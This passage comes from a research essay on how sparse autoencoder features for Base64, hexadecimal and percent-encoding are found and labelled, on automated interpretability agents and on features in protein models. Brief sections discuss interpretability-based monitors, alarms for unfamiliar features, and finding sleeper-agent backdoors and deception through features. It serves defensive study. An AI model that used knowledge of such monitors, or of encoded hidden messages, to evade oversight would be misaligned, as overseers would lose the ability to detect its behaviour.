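The percentages are not directly comparable because the sample texts differ. Some samples are web pages and code, while the two for Gemma 3 27B are conversations with chatbots.

A label that mentions Base64 can describe a feature that fires on encoded strings, as A/1/2357 does, or one that fires on sentences about Base64, such as "decode the attachment before opening it". The label "references to base64 encoding" could mean either, and the tokens that this Llama feature promotes don't show which. According to Neuronpedia, they include "/Base", which might begin a file path, but also "Nail" and ".twig", and the ten highest weights are all between 0.06 and 0.08. The sample is also small, with 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, and 0.001% of that is about 31 tokens.

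The Llama 3.1 8B Instruct feature is more likely to be one that fires on strings. One label on Neuronpedia mentions images in data URIs, which are web addresses that contain the data itself, usually in Base64. But another automatic label is just "fv", and the feature promotes tokens such as "Legislation" and ".createElement", which have no obvious connection with Base64.

These promoted tokens are weaker evidence than the logit weights in the one-layer model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a feature at layer 11 can affect the output through the 20 layers that follow, and the logit weights don't measure those effects. A feature could be important for predicting Base64 even if its logit weights look random.

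For the Gemma 2 27B feature, which is closer to the output, the promoted tokens are more informative. Neuronpedia lists "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded" among them. These tokens would help predict text about Base64, where "64" often follows "base", but not the contents of an encoded string. (Gemma's tokenizer splits 64 into 6 and 4, which would explain the "6".) The list also includes "-\*-", which often appears in the line that declares a source file's text encoding. The feature therefore probably responds to discussion of encodings, perhaps not only Base64. It is active on about one token in 3,200, which seems too often for mentions of Base64 alone.

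Neuronpedia gives the Gemma 3 12B feature two conflicting labels, "base64 encoding" and a description of long identifiers such as hashes and transaction codes. The second label fits somewhat better, because the tokens the feature promotes most are "a", a comma and "the", which could follow an identifier in a sentence but not continue a Base64 string.

The layer-16 feature in Gemma 3 27B shows the opposite pattern. On Neuronpedia, the tokens it suppresses most include "is", "of", "was" and "to". This fits the label "Base64 encoded strings", because the SoLU neuron also suppressed common English words. But the tokens that the Gemma feature promotes are mostly fragments and words from other languages, such as the Italian word for June.

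Neuronpedia labels the same model's layer-31 feature "base64 and hex strings". If the label is right, one feature in a dictionary of 65,000 covers two encodings that had separate features in the one-layer model's dictionary of 512. Comparing this feature with the one at layer 16 wouldn't show whether a Base64 feature splits, because the two dictionaries differ in layer as well as size.

Neuronpedia's labels for GPT-2 small features are similarly ambiguous. One feature has two labels, one about alphanumeric strings and the other about terms for encryption and security keys. Another promotes "encrypted", "encoding" and "decrypt", so it more likely concerns words about encoding than encoded strings. A third has a label about PGP fingerprints, which are hexadecimal strings that identify encryption keys. According to Neuronpedia, this third feature belongs to a series that Joseph Bloom made to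 study feature splitting. That series would be a good place to look for Base64 features at several dictionary sizes.

A researcher could separate strings from talk about strings with two kinds of test text:

- explanations of Base64 that contain no encoded data
- encoded data with no surrounding explanation.

Examples taken from the web often contain both encoded text and mentions of it. A line of code may contain the word "base64" and then a long encoded string, so a feature's examples can look right whether it responds to the word or to the string. Some features may also fire on both. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to concrete instances of something as well as to abstract discussion of it, including one for security flaws in code.

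### Hexadecimal and web addresses in Gemma

The evidence is clearer for some other encodings. One feature at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B has three automatic labels on Neuronpedia, and all three refer to hexadecimal. The longest label also refers to commit hashes, which identify versions of a program's source code.

This feature promotes the digits 8, 7, 3, 9 and 1 more than any other tokens. We would expect this if the tokenizer explanation of the Base64 digit feature is correct, because Gemma's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. But this is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the feature may fire mainly on letters and its logit weights leave out the effect of later layers.

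According to Neuronpedia, the same dictionary has a separate feature for percent-encoding, even though this encoding uses hexadecimal digits. Web addresses can't contain certain characters, so software replaces each byte of those characters with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A space becomes %20, for example.

A feature in Gemma 3 27B shows how confusing such text can be. It comes from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Its label on Neuronpedia is a jumble of unfinished notes by the labelling model, but the notes quote some of the text on which the feature fires. One example contains

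playst%2Caps%2C465

and the tokens that activate the feature include "Caps". The notes suggest that this may be the word "caps" in a search. But %2C is an encoded comma, so the text really says "playst,aps,465", and "caps" isn't in it. The tokenizer joined the C of the encoded comma to the three letters after it.

Another quoted example begins with %CF%81%CE%B7%CF%82, the percent-encoded UTF-8 bytes of the three Greek letters ρης. Like ICAg, it makes sense only to someone who knows how to decode it.

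### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The largest studies do not show whether Base64 features split in commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe many features, including ones for code errors, functions that add numbers and famous people, but none for Base64.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Their main text doesn't describe a Base64 feature either, so neither study documents Base64 splitting.

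The models may still have such features, because both papers discuss only a tiny fraction of their dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues concentrated on abstract and safety-relevant features. They often searched by giving the model a prompt and seeing which features fired most strongly. The same method would work for Base64, with an encoded string as the prompt.

Feature splitting does occur in Claude 3 Sonnet. The published example is a San Francisco feature, which Templeton and colleagues traced across the three dictionaries by looking for features with similar directions and related meanings.

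| Concept | Smallest dictionary | Middle dictionary | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, one-layer model | 1 of 512 | 3 of 4,096 | "many more" of 16,384 |
| San Francisco, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 of 1 million | 2 of 4 million | 11 of 34 million |

From the smallest to the largest Sonnet dictionary, about 2%, 35% and 65% of features are dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding these, there is one San Francisco feature for every 1.0 million, 1.4 million and 1.1 million features, so the city's share stays roughly constant. The share for Base64 falls from one in 512 to about one in 1,300 between the first two dictionaries. With counts as low as one, two and three, the difference could easily be chance. How often a concept appears in the text also affects how large a dictionary must be before the concept gets its own feature.

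The San Francisco example also can't show whether Base64 features would split the same way in a larger model. The city's finer features represent more specific concepts, whereas the split between Base64 letters and digits probably comes from the tokenizer.

A larger model could also represent encoded text in a way that the one-layer model probably can't. Large language models can often decode short Base64 strings, so features for the contents may fire as well as features for the encoding. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature would make a good test, because it already fires on descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In Base64, the bridge's name is

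R29sZGVuIEdhdGUgQnJpZGdl

If the feature fired on this string but not on the encoded names of other bridges, the model would probably have decoded the string by the middle layer. Templeton and colleagues do not report testing this.

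## Can language models read such features without a human expert?

The labels on Neuronpedia come from automated interpretability, in which a language model writes and tests explanations of features in place of a human reviewer. Most dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labels go wrong, gives their typical size as 16,384 to 262,144 features. A language model has also been trained on text about far more specialist subjects than any one reviewer knows, which may help it interpret a feature like A/1/1544. The result depends heavily on which examples the model is given and whether it can run experiments.

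### How automated interpretability works

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain neurons, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAE features later that year. It has four steps:

1. A program collects short passages in which the feature fires, along with some in which it doesn't, and writes the feature's strength beside each token on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes an explanation of what makes the feature fire.
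3. A model that sees only the explanation predicts the feature's strength on each token of some new passages.
4. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, which is the explanation's score.

Bricken and colleagues used 49 nine-token passages to generate each explanation and 60 to test it. The test set had 30 passages from different levels of activation, ten random passages, and 20 that contained the feature's top tokens in other contexts. Those 20 can reveal when an explanation names a token but the feature depends on the surrounding text.

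A high score shows only that the explanation works on the tested passages. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's research on SAEs, repeats the advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

### The 2023 results

The blinded study by Bricken and colleagues covered 412 activation ranges, and the median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Each range was one band of activation strengths, so weak activations counted as well as strong ones. One author gave points for confidence in an explanation, its fit with the activations, its fit with the logit weights, and its specificity. A score of 0 meant the author could not form any hypothesis.

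In a second automated test, Claude read an explanation of where a feature fires and judged whether the feature promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder to pass with a superficial explanation, because a description of the text that activates a feature must also help predict how the feature affects the model's output.

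The poor results for neurons may not hold for current models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures measure different things.

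Some of the change comes from better tools. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It often detected that "boat" would come next, but the labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### How a vague label can score well

If a language model labeled A/1/1544 "Base64 strings", the label would leave out the distinction between encoded text and other Base64, which is what makes the feature interesting. The label would still score well, because it fits every example on which the feature fires and excludes nearly all other text. It would also do well on the test of promoted tokens, since all three Base64 features promote tokens such as zf, mF and Gp. The human scorer could have given it most of the 14 points.

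Later pipelines often replace the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions, which cost less to run. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) asked a judge model which passages activate a feature, or whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. A small calculation shows how the choice of passages affects such a test. Suppose the test uses 50 passages on which A/1/1544 fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and the feature fires on all encoded text and nothing else. Suppose also that the judge always recognises Base64, but may or may not be able to tell what it encodes.

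| Share of the non-firing passages that are other Base64 | "Base64 strings" | "Base64 that encodes text", if the judge can tell | "Base64 that encodes text", if the judge guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Half | 75% | 100% | 63% |
| All | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Base64 is rare, so a test with random passages is close to the case in the first row. In that case, the correct label can at best tie with the vague one, and it scores lower if the judge can't recognise encoded text. A pipeline that kept the highest-scoring label could therefore discard the correct one.

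One remedy is to choose harder negative examples, such as passages that activate the letter feature but not A/1/1544. Ma and colleagues (2025) developed a general version of this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searching for sentences that resemble a feature's examples but do not activate it. The 20 passages with top tokens in other contexts served a similar purpose in the 2023 test. Such passages would help less with a token like ICAgICAg, which rarely appears outside encoded text.

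Harder examples show that a label is too broad, but someone still has to find a better one. *DECODE* calls a split "incoherent splitting" when the boundary between the two features is arbitrary, as when each fires on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Before anyone decoded the strings, the boundary between the letter feature and A/1/1544 would have looked arbitrary too, so a labelling system that reports "no discernible distinction" may have missed a real one.

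### Recognising and decoding

Bricken has described a case in which a person labelled a feature "Latin words" and the model identified the words more specifically as names of plants. The person's label was correct but too broad, as "Base64 strings" would be for A/1/1544.

The plant names were visible in the examples, so the model needed only to know them. But to read the contents of a Base64 string, the model has to think of decoding it and then find where the groups of four characters begin, which is hard to do reliably without a program.

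However, ICAgICAg probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on a lot of code, and the model may associate it with indentation. The step that depended on luck in 2023 could therefore be easier for a language model than for most people.

### Agents that run experiments

Newer systems let the labelling model test its explanations. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations based on a feature's ten strongest examples. For each one, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and a program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or writes a different test, and the cycle repeats.

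The comparison with Neuronpedia's method used GPT-5 and the same examples for both methods, so the experiments account for most of the difference. It covered ten features at each of four layers in three models, and the table averages the results over those 12 layers.

| Test of the label | Neuronpedia's method | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| New text written from the label activates the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
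| The label predicts activations on unseen text | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The ordinary labels worked much worse for producing new examples than for predicting activations, as would happen if they were too broad. One feature in Qwen3-4B, for example, was labelled "English negative contractions", meaning words ending in "n't". The feature did not fire when Han and colleagues tried "won't" and "don't", and the revised label covers only "can't".

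The same kind of test could show that the label "Base64 strings" is too broad, but only if the test strings include an encoded image, an encoded key or encoded random bytes. A language model asked for some Base64 might well write only SGVsbG8gV29ybGQh, which encodes "Hello World!". A/1/1544 should fire on that string, so the label would pass the test.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measure both kinds of error with their agent, DAFI. A language model writes some prompts that fit the label and others that are close to it but fall outside. The agent records the share *A* of the first group that activates the feature and the share *B* of the second group that doesn't, and combines them in a score:

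*S* = 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*)

Both shares must reach 0.8 for the label to pass. Here is how this could work for A/1/1544, with invented figures:

| Label | Test prompts | *A* | *B* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 strings | All the Base64 encodes text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base64 strings | Half the Base64 encodes text | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The token ICAgICAg | The nearby prompts are mostly other encoded text | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

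Other Base64 text fits the first label, so it can't be used as a "nearby" prompt for that label. The test can reveal that the label is too broad only if the prompts that fit it are varied enough to include other Base64 text.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's labels scored 91.4% on this measure and SAGE's scored 78.3%. DAFI also describes how a feature affects the model's output. Among the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both the activating text and the effect, 70.7% had effects that differed in meaning from that text. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and promote "cute". Describing the two separately would make Neuronpedia labels like "base64 encoding" less ambiguous.

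DAFI's tools retrieve examples, change a feature's strength and insert candidate tokens into a short template such as "The {token}". The template tool can test every token in the model's vocabulary, so it could find those that activate a Base64 feature even if the sample texts contain very few of them. But it would miss any feature that needs several tokens of Base64 to activate.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which one agent extracts features and another forms, tests and refines explanations.

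### Adding a decoder

A decoder would be easy to add to such an agent. General-purpose coding agents can already run one, because they can execute code. Liu and colleagues included one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in their comparison. With no budget limit, it scored 94.0% for its descriptions of what activates a feature, slightly above DAFI, though on only 25 features. It used about 13.3 million tokens per feature, roughly 18 times as many as DAFI.

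An agent could try a decoder on every random-looking string without first suspecting a hidden message, because decoding takes little compute. The earlier estimate for chance matches suggests that this would cause few false alarms. If 20 examples of 200 characters for each of 4,096 features were all random Base64, decoding from every possible starting point would produce only about 0.25 printable runs of 18 characters in total. Real examples contain far less Base64, but ordinary words and identifiers made of Base64 characters are not random and would need a separate check.

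The agent could also remember what worked. DAFI stores successful revisions and distils general advice from them, which raised the share of new features that passed all its tests from 58% to 92%. Useful advice here would be to try decoding strings that look random, and one success with Base64 could lead the agent to try hexadecimal and percent-encoding too. However, the agent can use a decoder only if someone has put it in the toolbox or the agent knows how to write it.

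Such an agent should also run the synthetic-string test described earlier. It should generate the strings with a few lines of code, because a language model can't be trusted to produce random strings by itself.

### Does the feature fire on everything its label describes?

A label can also overstate what a feature detects because the feature is unreliable. If A/1/1544 failed to fire on an encoded letter, the explanation could be wrong or the feature could have missed a case. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing sensitivity with a feature's examples instead of a label. When they also gave the generating model automated descriptions in early trials, its texts were less likely to activate the feature. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general or imprecise.

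Their results also show only a weak correlation (0.24) between interpretability scores and sensitivity across 2,061 features. Some features with low interpretability scores and high sensitivity looked interpretable on inspection, so noise in the automated scoring caused part of the disagreement.

The test would be hard to apply to encoded text. The generating model would have to write new Base64 that decodes to something readable, but it could instead write strings that look like the examples but decode to nonsense. If the feature then did not activate, its sensitivity score would fall because of the generator's mistake. Encoding real documents with a program would avoid this problem.

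### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features without example texts by comparing each feature's directions with the model's representations of tokens. The encoder direction indicates which tokens activate the feature, and the decoder direction indicates which tokens the feature promotes, much as logit weights do. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

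By this definition, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models are semantic, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that are semantic, judged by the tokens they promote, rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. A language model that judged the features without seeing these classifications mostly agreed with them. Ablation also supported the classifications. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

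The method can process a whole dictionary with little compute, and it does not depend on finding rare text. But its spelling criterion suits features for a word and its variants, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". Turning any of the tokens zf, mF and Gp into another means changing both characters. A Base64 feature would therefore probably fail this criterion and count as non-semantic, although anyone who knows the encoding would see that the tokens belong together. Liu and Deng use the result to argue that semantic descriptions alone can't capture what every feature does, and they do not treat non-semantic features as meaningless.

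### Translating activations into text

Some researchers train a model to describe activations directly, without using features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into a written explanation. The second, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation from that explanation. The pair is trained to lower the average squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

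The structure resembles an SAE, with an explanation in place of the list of feature strengths. The loss doesn't require the explanation to make sense to a person, so the team first trains both copies on text summaries written by Claude. It also penalises the first copy if its writing drifts too far. The reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60–80% after full training. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowers the figure only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a hidden code.

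The explanations can lead to discoveries that the researchers then confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

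For Base64, such a system could avoid the labelling problem. Given the activation for ICAgICAg, it might write that the text is encoded source code with indentation. If the model represents that detail, mentioning it should improve the reconstruction, so training would favour the more precise description and penalise a vague one such as "Base64 string" to the extent that it loses information. The usual test of an SAE label might not penalise the vague description at all.

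However, the explanations often contain false details. For example, one about a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. "This is encoded text" would be a fairly general claim, while a claim about what the text says would be more specific and so less trustworthy, but readers can check both by decoding the text.

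A researcher could also test whether the model uses the distinction between encoded source code and encoded images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its related words in an explanation of a half-written poem, then turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time. If the explanation describes something the model uses, a similar edit from "encoded source code" to "encoded image" should make fragments like mF less likely.

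These systems now have a larger role at Anthropic, which found the Base64 features. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

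### Rare and technical features

Direct measurements of labelling accuracy on rare or technical features are hard to find. The main studies sample features from whole dictionaries, so the average result can be good even if results are poor on the few features that require specialist knowledge.

Tests that need many examples also exclude the rarest features. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 examples from 2 million tokens. A feature active on 0.001% of tokens, like several of those with Base64 labels on Neuronpedia, would fire on only about 20 tokens in a sample that size. They also excluded features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the features in million-feature dictionaries. The reported scores are therefore least informative about the features for which automated labels would be most useful, since a human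 reviewer is also unlikely to have seen enough examples of them.

Researchers could use encoded text to test how well language models label such features without an expert, because a program can check the answers. They would collect features that separate one kind of encoded data from another and confirm each distinction with synthetic strings. They would then give the same features to three labelling systems: a language model that sees only examples, an agent that can run the model under study on new text, and an agent that also has a decoder. They would mainly compare how often each system finds the distinction, using negative examples from the same encoding.

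A/1/1544 would be a convenient first test but a poor final one, because the 2023 paper is public. A newer language model may have been trained on the paper's finding that one of three Base64 features responds to encoded ASCII text, and could repeat it without examining the feature. Less familiar encodings would be a fairer test. A monitor that only flags unusual features might not need labels, but somebody would still have to work out what a flagged feature meant.

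## What does the case suggest about features tied to other specialist knowledge?

Bricken and colleagues could interpret A/1/1544 because one of them happened to know Base64 well. In the March 2024 interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether smarter models would be harder to interpret, since understanding features like this one requires specialist knowledge. He imagined a model proposing a million-line change to a program and wondered whether any human could tell two of the model's features apart.

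His worry covers two problems. A team may lack knowledge that other people have, in which case it can ask them, or a model may have learned something that nobody knows. The Base64 feature is an example of only the first, because many programmers would recognise ICAg as three spaces. Studies of models trained on proteins, DNA and chess come closer to the second, which is harder.

### Flagging unfamiliar features

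Bricken's first answer was to use anomaly detection. He said that an unfamiliar feature firing for the first time is a warning sign, even before anyone knows what the feature means.

This alarm would not have helped with A/1/1544. Encoded text is an ordinary part of the training data, and the team already had plenty of examples on which the feature fired but couldn't explain them.

For rarer features, the alarm's usefulness depends on how much text researchers have already run through the model. Suppose a dictionary has a million features that each fire on one token in a billion, independently of one another:

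| Tokens already seen | Features that have not fired yet | First firings in the next million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 905,000 | 905 |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | 368 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 0.05 |

After 100 million tokens, the alarm would go off about once every 1,100 tokens, almost always for a harmless rare subject. After 10 billion, it would go off rarely enough to be useful. But by then nearly every feature would count as familiar, including any that had already fired but that nobody understood.

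The alarm also works only if the SAE has learned the relevant feature. In the same interview, Bricken described applying SAEs to "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. He called it an open question whether a dictionary would reveal the hidden behaviour without text that sets it off. One idea, which he presented as hypothetical rather than tested, was to compare a model's features before and after such training. If the other features have moved away from some region of activation space, researchers could search for an input that activates that region.

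In a 2025 follow-up, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel objected that researchers might find a feature without knowing whether it explains deception or something else. Bricken argued for searching broadly, without assuming what deception will look like, and for using simpler detectors as well. That is a good reason to use an unsupervised method, but it doesn't answer Patel, who asked how to understand a feature after finding it.

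The same gap limits the argument that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't specify it in advance, even if it is familiar once someone names it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline. Encoded text was unknown in this sense. Success with such concepts is weak evidence that SAEs can also help researchers discover concepts that nobody would recognise even after seeing the examples.

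### Falling back on a coarser feature

Bricken also suggested that researchers could fall back on a single Base64 feature. The smallest dictionary already has one, A/0/45, and anyone who recognises Base64 can name it. But this feature fires on both encoded text and encoded images, so researchers who use it lose the distinction that the team discovered.

The label "Base64" is good enough for someone who only wants to know why a model predicts a token like zf, but not for someone looking for hidden messages. Bricken mentioned that people can write to current models in Base64 and get replies in the same encoding, so whether a string contains a sentence or a picture could be important.

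The coarse label is more useful for deciding which expert to ask. The three features of the middle dictionary have similar directions, so a reviewer who had identified the letter feature could guess that A/1/1544 was also related to Base64. Bricken similarly said that seeing which strings the feature fires on "gets you a lot of the way there".

This only works if the coarse features are themselves recognisable, which Patel doubted. He asked why a biology feature should divide into narrower biology features rather than into something that makes no sense to a person. He cited a paper on a Mistral model built from many sub-networks, called experts, none of which appeared to specialise in a subject such as chemistry. Bricken had not read the paper, but replied that the neurons inside an expert are probably polysemantic too, so an expert could look unspecialised even if the model's features were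 well organised.

Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet provides some support for this. They mapped the features whose directions were closest to that of an immunology feature. One group concerned weakened immune systems, and near it were groups for particular diseases, immune responses and the organs involved. Features for antibodies and vaccines lay in another direction on the map, and those for legal immunity were far from the medical ones. An immunologist would find this arrangement sensible, but it is only one neighbourhood, and the team picked it for close study.

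### How Base64 differs from other specialist knowledge

Chen's guess was very easy to check because base64 has an exact public definition, and once software has decoded a string, anyone can see whether the result is readable.

In most other specialist fields, it is harder to check what a feature detects than it is with Base64, where anyone can run a decoder. A doctor who suspects that a feature detects an early sign of a disease has no such tool, and another doctor may disagree about the same example. A claim about a protein may take a laboratory experiment to settle. Some knowledge, such as the format of a company's internal files, isn't public.

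Base64 is unusually difficult in one respect, though, because a string like dHVy gives a reviewer nothing to look up. Most specialist features in a language model probably fire on text that specialists wrote, which is full of terms a reviewer can search for. Someone who knows no immunology can still look up "immunoglobulin", for example. The comparison with Base64 is therefore closest for models trained on sequences without words, such as proteins and DNA.

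### How common must a concept be to get its own feature?

Patel's question assumes that the SAE has found the specialist feature and only the interpretation is missing. Base64 was common enough to get its own feature in a dictionary of 512 features, but many technical concepts are much rarer. Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts have features in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

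For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. The explanation "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just count, but it would not if "such as" replaced "especially".

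Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, covered only about 60% of London's boroughs. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so the model contained much more information about London than the dictionary's features represented.

The team then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that still fire). The approximate thresholds in the table are calculated from the shares of dead features that the team reports.

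| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency that gives about an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this could be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If an SAE gave features to the most common concepts first, its millionth feature would represent a concept ten times rarer than its hundred-thousandth.

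A technical concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 83 times too rare for the largest dictionary. Researchers would need roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of finding it, or nearly 3 billion features in total if 65% were dead again.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in training, an SAE with 83 times as many features also needs 83 times as much training data. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of 83², or about 7,000.

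Even if training succeeded, researchers could easily overlook the feature. A working feature that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so the team's test would probably count it as dead. Collecting 20 examples of it for an expert to read would take about 20 billion tokens.

The threshold is only a rough guide for specialist concepts. The team chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could express, and counted each by searching for its word between two spaces. This method overcounts an element like lead, whose name is also a verb. It also doesn't work for a distinction like encoded text versus encoded images, which no single word expresses.

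It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's determines whether it gets a feature. The two were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so the team could not separate the two effects. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of papers on its subject. If frequency in the SAE's data is what matters, a dictionary trained on those papers might need only about 100,000 live features to include the concept. Switching to specialist text would help less if the effect depends on the model's training data.

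A concept without its own feature can still be present in the activations. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A technical concept could likewise be spread over several features with familiar labels, and a reviewer might need expertise to recognise what they mean together.

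### Features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a long string of letters, using one letter for each kind of amino acid. The string has no words or spaces, and most people find it as hard to read as Base64. ESM-2 is a language model trained to predict missing letters in such strings. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer.

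Very few people could interpret so many features by hand, so Simon and Zou relied on Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database in which experts had already recorded where each protein has elements such as binding sites and structural regions. They compared every SAE feature with 433 of these annotations on 25,000 proteins, then tested the matches on another 25,000. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both sets.

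| | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| ESM-2's own neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled model still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, much like the single-token features in the 2023 control. The biological matches must therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

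Simon and Zou adjusted the usual F1 score because the features were often much narrower than the annotations. For example, f/7653 fires on just two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. In the test set, it never fired outside these domains, but it covered only 1.1% of their amino acids, which would give an F1 score of about 0.02. The score rose to 1 when Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it.

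The adjustment is reasonable, but it means a perfect match can still be a coarse label. A biologist can tell from the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" where f/7653 fires, but not why it fires at those two positions, much as the label "Base64" isn't enough to explain A/1/1544. Simon and Zou looked more closely at three features with similar directions that all fire in the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes. They compared where each one fired on the protein's structure and found that one responds to a helix and a sheet just before the site's catalytic loop, while the others respond to different areas near the loop.

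Swiss-Prot annotations provide labels for fewer than 20% of the features. For a sample of 1,200 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions and used them to predict how strongly each feature would activate on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. One description identified a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that appears in proteins with quite different functions. The predictions for this feature were less accurate than those for the features shown beside it, which correspond to two better-known motifs.

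This check could pass a description that is wrong about which amino acids the feature responds to. Claude saw database information about each new protein and predicted only the feature's highest activation anywhere in that protein, so a description could pass by naming the right family of proteins.

Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. The feature f/939 fires on one amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou found that InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. The InterPro entry shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, but the sequence around the activated position also closely resembles the labelled examples.

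Another feature fires beside the places where certain bacterial enzymes hold a sugar compound and a magnesium ion. Only one of the proteins Simon and Zou examined had these binding sites marked, so they used the feature to propose sites in the others that no database records. These proposals, according to Simon and Zou, need further validation, whereas running a decoder was enough for encoded text.

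Researchers also tested some features in the protein language model ESM-2 by changing their activations. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features activate on this pattern. When the researchers increased the activation of one of these features at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three places later. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position. This is strong evidence that the three features represent the repeating pattern, though the researchers chose this example because the effect was easy to measure.

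### Features in a genome model

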